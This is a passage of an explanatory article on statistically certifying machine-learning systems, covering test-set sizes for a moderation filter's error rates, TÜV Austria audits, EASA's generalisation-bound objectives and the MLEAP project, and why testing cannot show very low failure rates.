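| True risk at most 3% | 1,000 texts | 20 | 56%, if its risk is 2% |
| True risk at most 3% | 2,200 texts | 52 | 90%, if its risk is 2% |
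| At most 10% of harmful texts missed | 88 harmful texts | 3 | 35%, if it misses 5% |
| At most 10% of harmful texts missed | 260 harmful texts | 17 | 90%, if it misses 5% |

A random sample of 2,200 texts contains about 88 harmful ones, which is too few for the second requirement. To find 260, reviewers would have to label about 6,500 texts.

If the filter must meet both requirements, the company doesn't have to divide δ between them. A filter that violates either requirement can be released only if it passes that requirement's test by luck, which has a probability of at most δ. The company needs to divide δ only if it also wants to publish both certified rates and claim that they hold simultaneously.

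### Failed tests, reports and new versions

If the filter fails, the company may improve it and try again on fresh texts, but every attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If ten successive versions all have a true risk just above the limit, the probability that at least one passes can reach 40%. The company can keep this probability to at most δ by dividing δ among the attempts as it would among repeated looks at the data, with half for the first, a sixth for the second, and so on. The test on 2,200 texts then allows 50 errors on the first attempt instead of 52.

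The report should let a reader repeat the calculation. For example, it might state that version 4 of the filter gave labels that differed from the reviewers' on 47 of 2,200 texts, drawn at random from all messages posted in May, and that this was the company's first attempt. The certificate for 47 errors is 2.7% at 95% confidence. If the company has promised to divide δ between attempts, it should calculate the certificate using that attempt's share of δ.

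Readers need the same details to interpret a system card, the document in which an AI developer describes a model and its safety tests. If a card gives a safety classifier's error rate as 2% without the sample size, the certificate at 95% confidence could be 2.25% (200 errors in 10,000 examples) or 9.1% (one error in 50). Readers also need to know whether the developer chose the classifier's cut-off on the same examples, and whether the examples came from real traffic or a benchmark.

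The company must run a new test whenever it changes anything it froze, unless it can bound the effect of the change, for instance by measuring how often the old and new versions disagree. Even small changes to a language model's input can matter. Levy and Perl cite evidence that minor changes to a prompt's wording or format that preserve its meaning make leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. The company also needs a new test after changes outside the filter, such as a new product, user group or moderation policy.

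### TÜV Austria's audits

The certification company TÜV Austria requires much the same test. In the white paper on its audit catalogue, Schweighofer and colleagues list three conditions for judging whether an AI system works as intended: a statistical definition of its application domain, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a statistical test of those requirements on independent samples from the domain.

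The definition of the domain must include the sampling strategy, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the test. Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate why with a system that detects scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If the sample is drawn at random from production, an accuracy of 80% could mean that the system classifies every blue part correctly and every red part incorrectly. If the sample contains equal numbers of each colour, an accuracy of 80% means that the system classifies at least 60% of the red parts correctly.

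The developer derives minimum performance requirements from the system's purpose, its legal obligations and a risk analysis. Statistical tests must then confirm every requirement at a significance level set in advance for the whole group of tests. This is somewhat stricter than the filter's release rule because it also limits the chance of wrongly confirming one requirement when the system fails another.

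A held-out certificate meets these conditions, but a PAC-Bayes or description-length certificate computed on the training data does not, however tight it is, because the catalogue requires independent test samples.

The auditors list basic mistakes that developers typically make. Some had test sets too small to support a conclusion, and some skipped statistical testing or based it on false assumptions. Others put images from the same video into both the training and the test data, or tested only on data from German-speaking countries although they planned to use the system across Europe. The white paper gives 99.5% accuracy as an example of a claim that needs statistical verification. Verifying it at 95% confidence takes at least 598 test examples without an error.

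### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explicitly asks for generalisation bounds. It first worked on them with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software based on neural networks. Their first joint report, published in March 2020, examined how neural networks generalise and proposed a development process with separate stages for managing data, training a model and verifying it.

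The second project ended in 2021. In its report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe how test-set results feed into the safety assessment of the whole system. They warn that evaluating several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantee unless the developer carefully controls this reuse. They also want developers to show that the guarantee still holds when the model moves from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware, and to check during operation that the inputs still fit the expected distribution.

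EASA turned these ideas into objectives for applicants in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024. The paper is guidance for future approvals and is not yet binding. Under objective LM-04, EASA asks the applicant to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". These are statements that, with probability above 1 − δ, the gap between a model's error in development and its error in operation is smaller than some ε. Under LM-14, the applicant must then check the anticipated bounds on the test set.

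The concept paper gives one example of a bound, which depends on the VC dimension d of the model family and the number of training examples n:

gap < √( [d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n ).

With a VC dimension of 1,000, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this formula allows a gap of 55 percentage points. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 124 million examples, while a held-out test needs only about 15,000 for the same margin, even using Hoeffding's inequality. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data. It says applicants can meanwhile use bounds from the testing phase, which don't depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set.

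EASA therefore accepts both kinds of certificate in principle. The concept paper mentions model compression as a way to get tighter bounds and allows for sharper training-data bounds in the future, so an applicant could submit a description-length or PAC-Bayes certificate for LM-04. The applicant would still need a held-out test, because other objectives require measuring performance on a test set. For safety-related applications, this set must share no data points with the training and validation sets. If the applicant changes the model or the data after a disappointing test, it may need a new test set.

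The check under LM-14 catches a bound that is lower than the measured error, but it can miss other invalid bounds. The published Pick-To-Learn certificate of 1.04% for digits appears to be lower than its own formula allows, but it would pass this check because the measured test error was only 0.25%. If the applicant uses a held-out bound for LM-04, checking it on the same test set adds no evidence.

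### Did the research project find usable bounds?

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways to meet the agency's objectives. MLEAP researchers from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tried selected bounds on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, detecting damage on aircraft, and advising drones how to avoid collisions. In *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude that the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones.

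The researchers also found that some measures based on the size of a network's weights get worse as generalisation improves, so a developer who relied on one could pick the wrong model. They recommend supplementing the bounds with hypothesis tests, simulations of different scenarios, conformal prediction (which gives a set of possible answers instead of one) and an analysis of the remaining errors, such as how the 5% of errors are distributed in a system with 95% accuracy. The report gives their views, which are not binding on EASA.

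In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI (AIN, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). The proposal, NPA 2025-07, responds to the EU AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA's accompanying summary covers only the proposal's purpose and scope and doesn't mention generalisation bounds, so it leaves unclear whether they will become a formal requirement.

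They do remain in the next version of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on which EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) say that the draft divides LM-04 into one objective to meet before the model's performance is known and another to meet afterwards. They consider the bounds from learning theory still too loose to meet the earlier objective for large neural networks. A held-out certificate seems well suited to the later one.

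No approval so far, in aviation or elsewhere, seems to have relied on a PAC-Bayes or sample-compression certificate. Lamb and colleagues argue that small adaptors can make formal certification practical for safety judges when labelled data are scarce, but their certificates are research results.

### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

An error rate of 3% may be acceptable for a filter but not for a flight control system. Levy and Perl put the aviation standard for safety-critical functions at no more than one failure per billion hours of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most ε requires about 3/ε trials without a failure.

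| Failure rate to show | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years, so the test would take more than three centuries even with a thousand copies of the system running day and night. Labelling three million texts at one minute each would take a reviewer about 28 working years, and the company would need another labelled set for every new version of its filter.

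These are also the most favourable cases, because they assume no failures. If the limit is one in a million, a single failure raises the number of trials needed from 3.0 million to 4.7 million. A system whose true failure rate is half the limit would still fail the shorter test 78% of the time, because one error is enough to fail it.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about flight software, as did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. Littlewood and Strigini also considered what a long record without failures implies about the future. If a system has run for 10,000 hours without a failure, and every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the probability that it runs for another 10,000 hours without one is only one half.

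Certifying a very low error rate from training data also takes many examples. If the classifier makes no training errors, a description-length or PAC-Bayes certificate is roughly C/n, where C is the certificate's penalty and n is the number of training examples. For the 80-bit safety adaptor, C was about 70, compared with 3 for a held-out test. Certifying an error rate of one in a million would therefore take about 70 million training examples, all classified correctly.

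A developer can claim a lower failure rate from fewer trials only by assuming something about the failures it hasn't seen. RoMA, the statistical method that Levy and Perl recommend for certification, relies on such an assumption. It makes many small random changes to an input and records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA uses the tail of that distribution to estimate how often a wrong answer would exceed a chosen level of confidence. The method can estimate a tiny probability even if no such failure occurred in the sample.

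The estimate depends on the shape of the tail, where there are few or no observations to check that shape against. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normality assumption doesn't hold for every kind of input. In a comparison on collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations. But if that means one percentage point, the error could be ten million times as large as a probability of one in a billion.

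### A certificate within a wider safety argument

The usual reply is that no one has to prove the safety of a whole system by testing one component. Developers of conventional flight software don't test it for three billion hours either. They follow a standard called DO-178, tracing the software back to its requirements at every stage and verifying that it meets them. Levy and Perl report that no commercial air crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified this way.

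This approach is harder to apply to neural networks, because their behaviour comes from data and nobody can trace a particular weight to a requirement. But engineers can sometimes build a system that remains safe when the network is wrong. Christensen and colleagues do this for simplified collision-avoidance systems, in which a large table gives the correct advice for every combination of positions and speeds on a grid. They train small networks to reproduce the table, check them against it at every grid point, and store the correct advice wherever a network is wrong. In operation, the system uses the stored advice if there is any and the network otherwise.

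For vertical manoeuvres, the networks were right at 97.77% of grid points on average, which leaves roughly 800,000 points where the correct answer has to be stored. With these stored answers, the combined system makes no errors on the grid and takes up 223 megabytes instead of four gigabytes. A less accurate network would need more stored answers but would not make the system less safe. The guarantee doesn't cover points between those on the grid, and the study uses simplified prototypes rather than the full systems.

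The company can't protect its filter like this, because it can't list every possible text along with its correct label. It has to rely on other safeguards, such as a second filter, user reports and human review. The company can use a certificate for the first filter to determine how many harmful texts these safeguards must be able to handle.

The company can't just multiply the error rates of its safeguards, though. If two filters each miss at most 1% of harmful texts and their errors are independent, both miss the same text at most once in 10,000 cases. But filters trained on similar data are likely to miss the same new slang. Without evidence of independence, the two certificates guarantee only that at most 1% of harmful texts get past both filters, which is the same limit as for one filter. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to running several separately written programs side by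 side, because no experiment could confirm that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

The company can test the two filters as one system, but showing a joint miss rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmful texts with no joint misses. It should also test each filter separately, because a joint result can hide that one filter contributes almost nothing. Schweighofer and colleagues list the failure to test parallel guardrails in isolation among the typical mistakes they found.
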